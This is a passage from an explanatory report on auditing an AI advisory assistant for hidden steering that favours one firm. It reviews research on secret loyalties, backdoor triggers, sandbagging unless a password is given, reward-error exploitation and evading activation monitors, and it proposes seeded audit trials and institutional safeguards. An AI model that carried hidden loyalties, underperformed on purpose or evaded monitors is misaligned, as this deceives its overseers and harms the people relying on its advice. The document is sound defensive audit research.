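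The ministry could look for individual steered answers instead. Suppose 0.1% of questions meet the supplier's condition, and the assistant then favours Firm A 70% of the time. Each question has a 0.07% chance of producing a steered answer, so the chance of seeing none in n questions is 0.9993 to the power n. That chance falls to 5% when:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9993 ≈ 4,300

The ministry therefore needs about 4,300 different questions for a 95% chance of getting at least one steered answer. Repeating questions hardly helps. If it asked each question five times, the assistant would almost certainly give at least one steered answer to any question that met the condition, but the ministry would still need about 3,000 different questions, and therefore 15,000 answers. Its existing 400 questions have only a 33% chance of including one that meets the condition, however often the ministry asks them.

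Someone also has to recognise the steered answer. The gaps on individual pairs have a standard deviation of 20 points, so a 30-point gap isn't unusual. If the gaps follow a bell curve around zero, about 290 of 4,300 pairs would show a gap at least that large in Firm A's favour without any steering. The ministry could reword those 290 pairs, ask them again and keep the ones where the gap persists, but some of those will still have an innocent explanation.

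A good guess about the condition makes the problem far easier. If the ministry suspects that the assistant favours Firm A only on loans above £100 million, it can write 40 pairs about such loans. The average gap on those pairs would be about 30 points, with a standard error of about 3.

The ministry can also test many guesses at once. Suppose officials list 20 features that might matter, such as the size of the loan, whether a foreign rival is bidding and whether the user claims to be a minister. They write 800 pairs and include each feature in a random half of them. Any three features then occur together in about 100 pairs, so even a condition that requires three features would produce a visible cluster of large gaps. Because there are 1,140 possible combinations of three features, some would show gaps by chance. The ministry would therefore have to disregard gaps smaller than about 8 points,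 but a 30-point shift would be well above that threshold. The design fails if the condition depends on a feature that isn't on the list.

### Audits for secret loyalties

A "secret loyalty" is a model's hidden tendency to advance a particular principal's interests. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested whether auditors could detect one by questioning a model. The models they tested encouraged extreme acts that would help a certain politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

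The auditors tried five fixed methods. In the first, they asked the model directly about its loyalties. In the next two, they wrote the opening words of a confession, either in the model's answer or in what looked like private notes, and let the model continue. In the fourth, they removed the chat format and had the model complete a plain sentence about its loyalty. In the fifth, they let the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. They collected 30 answers from each model with each method, and auditors who knew more repeated the whole exercise.

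| What the auditors knew | Share of answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition, but not the principal | 0% |
| The principal, but not the condition | 0% to 17% |
| Both | 0% to 33% |

The ranges cover the different methods and models. The first three rows suggest that an auditor with no suspect in mind is unlikely to find a loyalty by asking about it. These methods may still work occasionally, since zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

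Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor in which one AI model holds long conversations with the model being tested and a third model grades them. The grades barely separated the loyal models from untrained ones unless Petri was given both the principal and the condition. Even then, there were false alarms. People who read the conversations found loyal-looking behaviour in 40% of conversations with the smallest loyal model, but in 70% of conversations with the same model before its loyalty training. Petri was playing an angry supporter of the politician, and a weak model may go along with such a user whoever the politician is.

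Changing the named principal helps to distinguish loyalty from general compliance. Knowing the condition, the auditors ran the five methods on one model and named either the right politician or one of four others. They found evidence of loyalty in 18% of answers for the right politician and in 4% to 8% for the others. With 50 answers per name, that is 9 answers against 2 to 4, and the margins of error overlap, but the comparison is still better evidence than the 18% alone.

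The ministry is in a stronger position than most of these auditors because it already suspects a principal. It also doesn't need a confession, since paired questions measure the advice itself. When Lamerton and Roger gave their models test conversations that met the condition, the models acted for the intended politician about 70% of the time and for other politicians at most 1% of the time. A paired comparison would have quickly exposed a difference that large, but it is hard to write a question that meets the condition.

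Another black-box method, which doesn't require a guess, feeds each answer back to the model as its next question. Hasan and Hossain (2026) did this for up to ten rounds in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*. The text drifted away from the opening prompt, sometimes towards the material used in the model's last round of training. Loops that began with requests for a joke or a coffee recipe set off hidden behaviour in five of six models. Only 19.2% of the starting prompts worked, so an auditor needs to try several. The method also raised two false alarms. Asking the same prompt repeatedly instead worked for only one of 120 combinations of prompt and model.

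However, the hidden behaviour in that study consisted of openly malicious strings that a program could find by keyword, and favourable advice about Firm A contains no such string. The ministry might still get a hint from the method if conversations that begin with coffee repeatedly turn to battery factories.

Inspecting the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each of several training sets and rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. In a set where 12.5% of the conversations taught the loyalty, 5 of the 7 conversations with the top rating taught it. This fell to 3 of 5 when the share was 6.25%, and 1 of 3 when it was 3.125%. A sample of 100 from the first set should contain about 12 such conversations, so probably fewer than half received the top rating, though an investigator needs only one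 to know where to look.

The ministry shouldn't expect to do as well. Those conversations encouraged violence and sabotage, which a reader notices without knowing the principal. A training example that recommends a loan to Firm A looks like ordinary business advice, and the slant appears only in how often such examples favour the firm. The ministry could ask for every example that mentions either firm and compare how favourably they treat each one. Lamerton and Roger also warn that more sophisticated attackers may be able to create training data that looks harmless to any monitor.

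### Comparing a model's internal activity with a reference

With white-box access, an auditor can look for unusual processing even if the model has not given an unusual answer. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to compute the reply. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares the suspect model's activations with those of a reference model assumed to be clean.

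The two models will differ for many harmless reasons, so the method first removes as many of those differences as it can. The auditor takes roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and trains the reference to reproduce the suspect's activations on them. Hardly any of these prompts should meet a rare condition, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then gives both models a new collection of prompts and calculates how far apart they are on each one:

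score = sum over all layers of (1 − cosine similarity)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A low score therefore means the reference has learned to process the prompt as the suspect does, while a high score means the suspect is doing something the reference didn't learn from the ordinary prompts.

One of their test cases resembles what the ministry is worried about. A model favoured economic redistribution only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a position on policy. An auditor who asked policy questions from an anonymous account would have seen nothing wrong, while a government lawyer asking the same questions would have received slanted advice.

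Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, written by a model that hadn't been told about any hidden behaviour. They separately scored prompts that met the full condition and prompts that narrowly missed it.

| Prompts | Score, in standard deviations above normal |
|---|---|
| Federal affiliation and a policy question | 7.0 |
| Near misses | 3.7 |
| Discussing education policy | 3.1 |
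| Claiming to be a civil rights lawyer | 3.0 |
| Questions that assume certain political views | 2.8 |

"Normal" means a set of ordinary prompts in the first two rows and all 518 groups in the other three. The last three rows matter most in practice, because an auditor who doesn't know the condition has no prompts that meet it exactly. Here both halves of the condition showed up separately, among groups that didn't reliably set off the slant. An auditor who saw policy topics and claims of official status near the top of the list could test the two together with paired questions.

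The list still needs interpreting, because the top 5% of 518 groups is 26 groups, and many of them will have nothing to do with the hidden behaviour. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, this ranking scored 0.62, compared with 0.31 for a random order. When the full condition was met, this trigger also scored lowest of the eight planted in the study. The highest score was 205 standard deviations above normal, for a trigger made of two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*.

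The auditor needs the weights of the suspect model, which rules out most commercial products unless the developer runs the test. A suitable reference model can be equally hard to find. If the ministry's supplier had built the assistant by further training an open-weight model, the original would be an excellent reference for finding what the supplier changed. It would not help detect steering that both models share, whether from the original developer or another common source.

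The reference model can come from another family, but the test is then much weaker. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on two other planted behaviours. Prompts that met the condition scored 3 to 4 standard deviations above normal, compared with 7 to 10 with a related reference, and few or none of the ten highest-ranked groups were relevant.

Someone who knows about the test might try to keep the suspect's activations close to the reference's. In one experiment, adding that goal to the training reduced how often the hidden behaviour appeared when its condition was met, from every time to between 13% and 48% of the time. That is encouraging, but the experiment covered only one behaviour, quoting Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, and all the models in the study were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

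A high score doesn't establish intent either. When the researchers compared Alibaba's post-trained Qwen2.5 with its base model, politically sensitive topics about China ranked first among the 518 groups. The difference must have arisen in post-training, but the comparison can't show whether anyone intended it.

Researchers call comparing a model with an earlier or related version "model diffing". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a variant that averages the difference in activations over the first few words of unrelated text. An AI agent then uses the result to work out what the further training was about. If a general business assistant turned out to have been specially trained on battery firms, the ministry would want to ask why. But *Diff Mining* (2026) cites an argument that test models trained on one narrow subject are unrealistically easy to catch this way.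 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that it can be hard to tell whether a feature found in the later model came from the further training.

The ministry can't decide which of these methods to buy by comparing their published success rates, because the rates measure different things. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out that one method's developers counted how many triggered prompts it flagged, while another's had an AI grader score a written description of what the model had learned.

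If no clean reference exists, the auditor can use a set of trusted examples on which the model is known to behave normally. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how each change affects the model's confidence in its answers. If a new answer relies on the same internal processes as the trusted ones, the model's confidence in it should rise and fall with its confidence in them. If it doesn't, the model probably produced the new answer in some other way. They chose this method partly because attackers can disguise activations. It detected planted triggers in language models very accurately, including in models built to evade activation-based methods.

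This method only tests the prompts it is given and doesn't search for the condition that triggers the steering. The ministry would do better to run it on officials' real requests than on audit questions, because the steering is useful to the supplier only if some real requests trigger it.

### Blind auditing exercises

In most of the experiments above, the researchers knew what they had hidden. A blind exercise is a harder test, because the auditors are not told what is wrong with the model. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model whose concealed objective was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Three of four teams found the objective. According to *Diff Mining*, finding such behaviour could take researchers tens of hours.

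Every team in that exercise examined a model that had something hidden in it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) also included models with no hidden weakness, and the results were much worse. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had only odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the two underperformers without retraining the models. It caught one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three of the rest. It therefore classified one of the five models correctly, while tossing a coin for each would typically get two or three right.

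The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training a model on a single correct answer was enough to restore the full ability of both underperformers. But the same training sometimes improved a model that wasn't hiding any ability, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. The ministry would struggle to use this method anyway, because nobody can show the assistant the correct answer to whether Firm A deserves a loan.

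The auditors mistook the innocent models' strange habits for evidence of concealment. An auditor looking for favours to Firm A will likewise find something odd in almost any model. Taylor and colleagues also note that current models can behave differently when they are being evaluated, so the ministry should include officials' real requests among its questions.

A human team can't repeat a blind exercise once it knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent to audit 56 models built for the study, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when the user brought up specific legislation. The agent questioned each model using a given set of tools, then listed ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It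 succeeded if any guess was right.

| The agent's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| An adjustment to the model's activations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |
| A helper model that writes many varied texts for the suspect model to complete | 58.0% |

The honesty adjustment did harm because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed the false leads. More generally, white-box tools, which examine the model's internals, did less well than the best tools that only questioned it. This is only weak evidence against white-box methods, because the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5 (a small model from October 2025), often failed to use good evidence when it had some. In one case the internal data pointed to the right area, competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic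 questions about coding.

The most relevant case for conditional steering was a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this in ordinary conversation. When it could make the model write the user's messages, the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare users from different companies, and it then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the training method. The ministry could have any open-weight model write user messages, and a commercial one if the service allows it. If the invented users keep claiming to be officials who are considering Firm A, the ministry could test whether the model treats such officials differently.

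The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. It did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, succeeding 51.3% of the time on average across tools. It did worst on models that had learned from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing. Its average on those was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind a real steered model would resemble.

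Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the agent ten guesses per model and included no models without hidden behaviors. Their figures are therefore of little use for estimating how often the agent would raise a false alarm, which would matter a great deal to an accused supplier.

### A seeded trial

These published rates don't show how often the ministry's own audit would catch steering, or how often it would accuse an honest supplier. The ministry can measure both by hiding models it has steered itself among those being audited, much as airports test screeners by sending fake weapons through in luggage.

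A small team, separate from the auditors, would prepare a series of trial panels. Each would have nine models and 400 pairs of questions, like the real panel, but would concern two other firms, C and D. In some panels, the team would replace one model with a version that it has steered towards Firm C. It can steer open-weight models with further training and commercial models with a hidden system prompt. It should use both methods, since AuditBench found that the training method made a large difference. The team should also vary which model it replaces, so that the auditors can't learn where to look. It can reuse the remaining models' answers from panel to panel to keep the cost down.

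Other panels would contain a decoy in place of the steered model. One decoy might be biased against all subsidies, and another might write in an unusually blunt style. A third might have had extra training on accurate news about Firm C, to test whether the auditors can tell knowledge from favouritism. Every decoy should receive about as much extra training or prompting as the steered models, so that the auditors can't succeed merely by noticing which models have been altered.

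The auditors would work under the same time limit as in the real audit and wouldn't know how many panels contained a steered model. For each panel, they would record how confident they were that it contained one, which model they suspected and their evidence. Taylor and colleagues offer a sensible scoring standard. To win outright, their auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each compromised model was compromised and no more than 50% confident that any other model was, and a referee had to find the evidence reasonably clear. The ministry should set its own thresholds before the trial starts and reveal the answers only after all the panels are finished.

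Suppose the ministry runs 40 panels and gets these results:

| Panels | Number | Flagged | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model steered on every question | 10 | 8 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| Model steered under a rare condition | 10 | 2 | 20% | 6% to 51% |
| No steered model | 20 | 2 | 10% | 3% to 30% |

The ranges are wide because there are few panels. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate detection rates from ten models and one team of auditors. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur in fewer than 5% of cases, the ministry would need to run 59 panels with no steered model and get no false alarms. An automated auditor could handle that many, but its results would apply only to automated audits.

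Even rough rates help the ministry to interpret the real audit. Suppose it thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance that the supplier had steered the assistant on every question. Using the rates in the table, the chance after a clean result is:

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 2.4%

That is real reassurance. If the audit flags the assistant, the chance rises to 47%, which justifies an investigation but not an accusation.

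For steering under a rare condition, the same starting probability of 10% falls only to 9% after a clean result and rises to 18% after a flag. An audit with these rates provides very little evidence about such steering, and the ministry should tell ministers so when it reports that the assistant passed.

The trial can also show how rare the steering has to be before the auditors miss it. The team could steer models by 30 points on 10% of questions, then 3%, then 1%. If the auditors can find a condition that affects 3% of questions but not one that affects 1%, the ministry knows that the audit's limit lies between the two. It can then test whether adding the random features, or giving the auditors access to the weights, improves detection.

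Results from one model may not carry over to others. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, trained programs to recognise simulated tampering from how AI agents used their tools. The programs were right 92.7% of the time on the model they were trained on, but 49.2% on other models, which is no better than guessing. Training on all the models and including each model's identity in the data raised accuracy to 90.6%. Although this was one researcher's simulation of a different kind of attack, it is a good reason to seed several of the nine models and not just the most convenient one.

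The ministry's team can also plant only the kinds of steering it has thought of. A supplier with more money and a better idea might build steering unlike anything in the trial panels, and the measured detection rate wouldn't apply to it. If outside specialists prepared some of the steered models without telling the ministry how, the trial would be harder and its results more believable.

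## Organising the comparison and keeping it independent

A seeded trial needs one team to hide the steered models and another to look for them, and neither team should gain from the result. The rest of the audit needs similar separation, because someone has to write the questions, keep some of them secret, and tell ministers if the assistant fails. CMIP is a good practical guide to running a comparison among dozens of institutions, but it is less useful on independence, because the groups whose models it compares also have a large say in running it.

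### How CMIP works as an institution

A small CMIP Panel plans each phase and sets its scientific direction. The panel works under a group within the World Climate Research Programme whose members represent the modelling centres. Before starting a new phase, the organisers ask the centres whether they want one. Durack and colleagues write that CMIP would end if the centres didn't think it was worth the effort.

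The project also needed a host, and PCMDI, a centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, took on that role. The computing time it supplied for AMIP attracted 12 groups from around the world. Many of their models had never simulated more than a year. PCMDI then stored and distributed all the data until CMIP5 became too big for one laboratory and an international network of data centres took over.

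The archive uses a common format so that analysts can run the same program on every model's output. Each file contains one variable, and since CMIP3 each variable has had a fixed name, such as "pr" for the precipitation rate. The modelling groups had to rewrite their data in this format, which some of them didn't know, so PCMDI wrote software to help them.

| Phase | Planning began | Experiments | Data |
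|---|---|---|---|
| AMIP, first phase | 1989 | 1 | About 1 gigabyte |
| CMIP3 | 2003 | 12 | 39 terabytes |
| CMIP5 | 2008 | 37 | 1.5 petabytes |
| CMIP6 | 2013 | 322 | More than 16 petabytes |

Hewitt, Flato and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards provision of regularly updated climate data* that CMIP depends on grants and on work that the centres contribute in kind. It now also has a fully funded project office, hosted by the European Space Agency. Taking part mainly uses the centres' staff and computer time, and CMIP5 took so much of both that it blocked other research. When the organisers consulted the centres before CMIP7, the centres said they could not sustain another phase like the earlier ones.

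An AI audit would distribute the costs differently, because the auditor can buy answers from a commercial model without help from its developer. If an answer cost 5 pence on average, the 108,000 answers in the ministry's largest design would cost £5,400, probably far less than the staff.

### Criticism of CMIP's effect on research

Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues argue that CMIP has changed climate science without enough debate. Each phase became an international event, and every major group needed to have its newest and most comprehensive model ready for it. This drew effort away from simpler models, which leave out more of the climate but are easier to understand. Ecologists and economists use models of varying complexity, and Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues think climate science may be the only environmental science in which the most complex models dominate to this extent.

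They also object to the gap between people who build models and people who analyse them. Before AMIP, the people who analysed a model had usually helped to develop it and knew its weaknesses. Modellers now almost never use CMIP results to improve their models, although improving models was one of AMIP's main aims.

The third complaint is about the IPCC's timetable. In 2000 the IPCC approved 40 emissions scenarios, only a year before it published its third assessment, and most groups had time to run just two. To avoid a repeat, the organisers made scenarios part of CMIP and scheduled CMIP3 to suit the fourth assessment. They later skipped the number four so that CMIP's phase numbers would match those of the IPCC's reports. The deadlines for the fifth assessment put researchers under heavy pressure.

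Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues accept that CMIP made research more efficient, since groups no longer each had to design their own experiments and data formats. They question whether it made research more effective, meaning better suited to understanding the climate, but don't settle the question. Settling it is hard because nobody can observe thirty years of climate science without CMIP. The early FANGIO project is some evidence for their doubt, though, because it addressed one narrow question, collected little data and traced the models' disagreement to clouds.

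CMIP6's organisers tried to loosen the tie to the IPCC. They made the scenarios voluntary, and after the core experiments each group could run any number of the others. The CMIP Panel approved an additional comparison only if at least eight groups had committed to it. These changes removed the obligation groups had felt in CMIP5 to run everything, but the list of experiments still grew almost ninefold.

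CMIP7 has smaller "fast tracks", one of them designed to serve the IPCC and national assessments. Hewitt and colleagues would go further and separate the regular production of data from research. Most people who download CMIP data want simulations of the recent past or projections of the future. Under the proposal, the simulations would be updated every year and the projections every five years, eventually by a service separate from CMIP's research. Scientists could then run other comparisons at whatever pace suited their research.

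The plan needs steady funding. It would also tie the projections to another political schedule, that of the UN's five-yearly review of progress on climate change, and would do little to bring model builders and analysts together.

AI audits could run into the same three problems. If an audit compares only large language models, officials may assume that a language model is the right tool, even though a simple credit-scoring formula might judge the risk of default equally well and be much easier to check. The ministry could run such a formula alongside its nine models. Its audit team should include someone who has trained language models, because people who have only questioned them will find it harder to explain a gap. If the audit always comes just before a spending decision, the auditors will have to rush and the supplier will know when to expect them.

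### Writing and guarding the questions

An audit can mislead if it tests the wrong thing. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted patients' costs rather than how ill they were. Because health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Using a closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who checked only how well the algorithm predicted costs would have passed it.

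Ragnedda and Ruiu want every important audit to establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits or suffers from its errors, and who can contest its decisions. Who defined the problem matters for the battery firms because the ministry's 400 pairs test whether the assistant treats Firm A and Firm B alike, but can't show whether the government should guarantee loans to either. The ministry may also favour one firm. If the minister wants Firm A to win, officials have little reason to write questions that would expose a bias towards it.

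People outside the ministry, such as academic economists, should write at least some of the questions. Suppliers can comment on the method and the published examples, and may spot mistakes, but they shouldn't see the held-back questions. A separate custodian should keep those and hand them to the testers only when the run begins. A leak is easier to investigate when fewer people have seen the questions.

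### Checking that the tested model is the deployed one

A supplier that has steered its assistant has a reason to submit an unsteered copy, so the auditor should test the product officials use, through the same kind of account.

Specially prepared versions can still be useful. A developer might offer one that gives the auditor access to the model's internal activity, or one that never passes difficult questions to another model. The auditor can accept it as a clearly labelled extra entry and put the same questions to the deployed product. If the special version has a gap of 1 point and the deployed one a gap of 6, the supplier has to explain the difference.

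Checking for a match is easiest when the ministry runs the model on its own computers. The auditor takes a digital fingerprint of the weights, system prompt, document library and surrounding software, and later compares it with a fingerprint of the running system. If the supplier runs the model, the auditor may be able to use a signed record of the loaded software, which some processors can issue. The auditor can then check the fingerprint without seeing the weights, as long as the auditor trusts the processor's manufacturer and the record covers every part of the system.

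Otherwise the auditor has to compare behaviour. Suppose the assistant recommends a particular guarantee in 60% of 500 answers sent to the audit account, and in 70% of 500 answers sent to officials' ordinary accounts. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 500 + 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points

The 10-point difference is more than three standard errors, so the two accounts are probably not getting the same system. There may be an innocent reason, such as the supplier introducing an update gradually or the service sending some questions to a cheaper model at busy times. The auditor should send both sets over the same few days and mix the questions for ordinary accounts into officials' normal work, so that the supplier can't easily pick them out.

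Matching answers are weaker evidence than matching fingerprints, because a supplier could use the steered model only for large loans and the clean one for everything else. To check for this, the auditor can rerun officials' real requests from the ministry's records on the audited version and compare its advice with the advice the officials received. Most of the sample should be requests about loans and the two firms.

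The contract can make this easier. Ragnedda and Ruiu recommend that public bodies secure access to documentation, change logs, incident reports and independent testing when they buy a system. The ministry could also require notice of every update and several months' access to the previous version. A dishonest supplier could leave a change out of the log, but a behavioural test might expose the omission.

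### Repeating the audit and contesting its findings

Audits should be more frequent than CMIP's phases, which are years apart, because a supplier can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon. The ministry could borrow Hewitt and colleagues' idea of separate schedules, with a full audit once a year or after a major update, and a small check every month.

If the monthly check uses 100 new pairs, its standard error is 2 points, because the gaps on individual pairs have a standard deviation of 20 points. The full audit had a standard error of 1 point, so the difference between the two has a standard error of √(2² + 1²), or 2.2 points. At the usual 5% significance level, the ministry would flag any change larger than 4.4 points. Over twelve months, however, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 46%.

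Raising the threshold to 6.7 points would reduce that to about 3%, but the ministry would then usually miss a rise from 1 point to 6. It would do better to keep the lower threshold and treat a flag as a reason to ask several hundred more pairs before accusing anyone. Even this small check uses up 1,200 held-back pairs a year.

A supplier that repeats the test may find that a question misstated Firm B's debts or that the auditor left an old setting switched on. The published report should include the supplier's reply. If the dispute continues, someone other than the auditor should decide it, since auditors are poorly placed to judge complaints about their own work.

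Firm B also has an interest, because it may have lost a guarantee due to the slant without ever knowing that the ministry used AI. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that people affected by a system need practical ways to get information, challenge the data, reach a responsible official and obtain a timely remedy. If the audit finds a gap, the ministry should tell both firms and reconsider the affected applications without the assistant.

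### Government, scientists or a commercial auditor

| Who runs the audit | Main advantage | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|
| Government body | Legal power to demand access and act on the result | Ministers may prefer one result, or keep it secret |
| Scientific consortium | Open methods and specialist knowledge | Members may depend on AI companies for jobs or funding |
| Commercial auditor | Staff and procedures for regular work | It wants its client to hire it again |

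Outsiders can't judge an audit whose rules are secret, and secrecy is already an issue in the United States. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the federal government discussed a framework for the most advanced models with leading AI companies in August but did not publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it.

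A government may also want a particular result, as in the CAISI comparison of Chinese and American models described earlier. If ministers are possible principals, an audit office that reports to parliament is a better choice than a unit inside the ministry.

Commercial auditors have the opposite problem, since they may want to please the company they are auditing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, although she has an interest in the answer because she runs a firm that sells such audits. Forbidding payment by results removes the most direct incentive to please the developer, but an auditor can still hope for next year's contract if the developer chooses whom to hire.

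The three could divide the work. A consortium of universities could design the experiment and publish the method, as the CMIP Panel does. A public audit office could keep the held-back questions and use its legal powers to get access. Commercial firms could run the tests, provided the audit office chose and paid them. This would be slower than hiring one auditor, but a principal would have to influence several organisations to control the result.

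### What current rules require

As of December 2026, a few US rules provide for outside audits of AI developers, but their purpose differs from that of an intercomparison. Illinois has gone furthest, with a law signed in July 2026 that requires large developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls.

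The Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer also may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, but the developer can forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer must publish the report within 30 days but may remove trade secrets and security information. According to DLA Piper (2026), the final law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted report.

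These are useful safeguards, but the developer still selects the auditor. The Senate bill is also about catastrophic risk. It defines this as the danger that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by a model acting without human oversight, could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Slanted advice on a £50 million loan would fall well outside that definition.

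California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks. California's law is already in force, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that this does not oblige them to commission an audit.

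President Trump and AI company leaders agreed on the voluntary White House Accord on 29 September 2026. It includes independent audits, and Trump also plans a ten-person oversight board, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The six companies that signed it (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they also aim to have a committee of independent board members review compliance by the end of January, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the Accord lets companies decide the scope of their own oversight.

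None of these measures requires an auditor to compare one company's model with another's. Six auditors could examine six developers by six different methods, and nobody could compare the results. A modest amendment could require every auditor to include the same short set of paired questions and publish the answers in a common format. This would give regulators a basic intercomparison at little extra cost, although it would cover only the developers' models and not whatever suppliers add to them.

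### A proposal for an IPCC-like role at NeurIPS

To set common questions, experts must agree on which tests to trust. The EU's AI Act already requires some developers to evaluate their models with standardised methods that reflect the "state of the art", but researchers haven't agreed what that is. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, organise the search for agreement. In his view, researchers produce plenty of evidence and the International Scientific Report on AI summarises it well, but there is no established process for turning it into a consensus.

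His model is the IPCC. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions and disciplines. The authors reach conclusions by discussion rather than by vote, and use standard terms for how likely each one is. Where they can't agree, the report can describe the alternatives. Governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

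Bommasani suggests starting with small trials, such as a standing working group, a special category of papers for one year, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. One of the two objections he discusses is that policy is not the job of a scientific conference. He replies that NeurIPS already helps to form consensus by reviewing papers, that it accepts work on AI policy, and that its scope has widened throughout its history. He also chooses technical examples, such as which evaluations are reliable, and avoids political questions such as whether to regulate AI at all.

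The other objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely and reached consensus only after sustained effort. People who disagree about the dangers of AI may still agree on the need for better measurements, or on a procedure for reducing their uncertainty. This answer works well for an intercomparison, because researchers could agree on how to run a paired test without agreeing on what it will find. Bommasani concedes that the search for consensus can lead the IPCC to play down extreme possibilities. An audit committee might similarly leave out a suspicion that only one member takes seriously.

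Bommasani is less convincing about industry influence. AI companies help to fund NeurIPS, many of their employees attend, and some help lead it. He thinks the conference can manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. But a reviewer with a conflict can step aside from one paper, while the conference would still need its sponsors' money after publishing a standard that embarrassed them.

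Even if the proposal worked, someone else would have to run the models. The IPCC assesses climate research, while CMIP, a separate organisation, coordinates the simulations. A NeurIPS working group could similarly recommend how to measure a gap between two firms and how large a gap should prompt an investigation. But it would have no held-back questions, no access to the ministry's assistant and no power to make the supplier answer.
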